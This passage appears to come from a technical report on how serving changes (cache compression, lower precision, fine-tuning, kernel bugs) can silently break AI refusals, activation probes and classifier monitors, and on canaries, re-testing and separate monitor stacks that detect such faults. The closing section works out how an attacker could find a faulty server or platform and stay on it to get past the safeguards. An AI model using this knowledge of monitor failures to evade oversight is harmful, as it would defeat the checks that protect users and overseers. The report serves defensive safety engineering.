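The most direct remedy is to send a fixed set of harmful requests through the live service and check that the safeguards still work. Such a *safety canary* can detect a large fault on one server with few requests, because a working model refuses nearly all of them. With the same error rates as in the earlier sample-size calculations, an engineer needs about 100 answers each from before and after the fault to detect a fall in refusals from 99 to 90 percent, compared with 290 each for a fall in benchmark accuracy from 80 to 70 percent. If the router sends only 0.8 percent of the canary's requests to the faulty servers, the engineer needs about 300,000 answers from each period.

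Scoring refusals by keyword can create a false alarm when the model still refuses but uses different words. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, sent 200 harmful prompts to a small Qwen model, each with 2,048 tokens of filler before the request, and then discarded about 70 percent of the KV cache. A program that looked for typical refusal phrases counted 98.0 percent refusals before the discard and 80.5 percent after, while a classifier counted 99.0 and 99.5 percent. In the 56 cases where the two methods disagreed, a human reader agreed with the classifier 53 times.

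With a different set of harmful prompts, however, the classifier's count fell too, from 97.0 to 92.5 percent. An engineer who had tested only the first set would have missed this. Prompt length also matters. Without the filler, the phrase count did not change. A canary made of short prompts can't show what happens in long conversations, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts also do badly there.

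The service may also treat the canary as an attacker. OpenAI can move a Codex account to a weaker model after repeated flags, so a canary account would soon be testing the wrong model. If the company exempts the account from such measures, it has to make sure the safeguards themselves still apply. If the model refuses a canary request, the test won't show whether the probe and the classifier would have caught it unless it records each safeguard's result separately.

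A company can also monitor how often its safeguards react to ordinary traffic. If a probe normally escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, a server that has handled 1,000 exchanges should have escalated about 55. If it has escalated none, its probe is almost certainly broken. This check doesn't require harmful test prompts or complaints. It works less well for partial faults, because traffic differs between servers and times of day.

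### Re-testing after a change

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals on the exact stack that will serve users, with ordinary questions as a control so that engineers can tell a safety problem from general instability. He would test coarser number formats first, then batch size, then which requests share a batch. For a new cache format, Xu and colleagues propose a diagnosis that takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. It also identifies a repair, which recovered up to 97 percent of the lost refusals.

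Probes seem to need re-testing more after fine-tuning than after a reduction in numerical precision. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models, changed the models and ran the old probes again. He counted a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 as a serious decline, which occurred in 1 to 3 percent of cases after the model's numbers were stored at lower precision and in 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning. Probes for private information were the most fragile. Duan could repair the degraded probes he selected by realigning the activations, without new labelled examples.

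Duan compressed weights and activations, while Xu and colleagues compressed the cache, so the results aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a change can weaken refusals and leave the probe working, or the reverse. A company that re-tests only one safeguard could easily miss damage to the other.

A safeguard's verdicts should be compared case by case. Khatri found that a probe's overall accuracy understated the number of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

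Published safety policies contain little about serving changes. The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant deployment changes that made an earlier safety report inapplicable. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to update their safety report if they have reason to believe its justification no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, and material changes in how products use the model.

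A new cache format that removed a third of a model's refusals would arguably fall under the last two policies. But none of the three lists a new kernel, compiler or number format as a trigger, and the company would first have to know that refusals had changed, which it wouldn't if the error were silent. Anthropic did not say whether the evaluations it promised for changes to Claude Code's system prompt include safety tests.

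Re-testing can't replace canaries, because some faults appear without a change that anyone would think to test. A chip can wear out, and a late cache write may appear only when traffic grows.

### Separate stacks for monitors

A classifier that runs on different chips and a different engine is unlikely to share the main model's kernel or cache bugs. In the earlier example, if the fault disables refusal on 1 percent of requests but the classifier still works, the total share missed is about 0.30 percent instead of 1.25 percent.

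This works only if the classifier reads the exchange. If a probe decides which exchanges the classifier reads, a broken probe cancels the benefit. The company could also send the classifier a random 1 percent of the traffic that the probe has cleared. At Anthropic's escalation rate, this would add about 17 percent to the classifier's work. It wouldn't stop most of the harmful answers, but the company would discover the fault when the classifier flagged a cluster of cases that the probe had cleared.

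A probe can't be fully separate from the main inference engine, because it needs the model's activations. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe into SGLang and vLLM for a model from their company, Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8 percent when the probe shared a GPU with the model, and by 0.6 percent when it had its own GPU. The extra GPU protects the probe's arithmetic, but the activations still come from the main engine. In these tests, users received each token only after the probe had scored it. Under that rule, a crashed probe stops the answer instead of letting it through unchecked.

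Separate engines can also have the same faults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. The same is true of programs written by AI models. In one study, a majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Liu and colleagues found similar patterns of bugs across inference engines. A faulty router or harness can also pass the wrong text to both the model and the classifier.

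### The trade-off in running several platforms

Anthropic's use of several platforms limited the damage in 2025, because the bugs largely spared customers on Bedrock and Vertex AI. But the symptoms varied, which made the causes harder to find.

Dividing users among several platforms helps safeguards less than it seems to, because the average exposure to faults stays the same. Suppose each platform has a 1 percent chance of a serious fault on any given day. A company with one platform has a 1 percent chance that all its users are exposed. If it divides its users equally among three platforms, the chance that at least one is faulty rises to about 3 percent, but when a fault occurs, usually only a third of the users are exposed. The company also has to run every safety test on all three platforms.

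An attacker who can try all three platforms, though, needs only one to be faulty, so the number of days on which they can get past the safeguards roughly triples. The same applies to servers within a platform. If 0.8 percent of them have a fault that disables the safeguards, and each new session goes to a random server, an attacker has an even chance of reaching a faulty one within 87 sessions, and sticky routing would then keep them on it.
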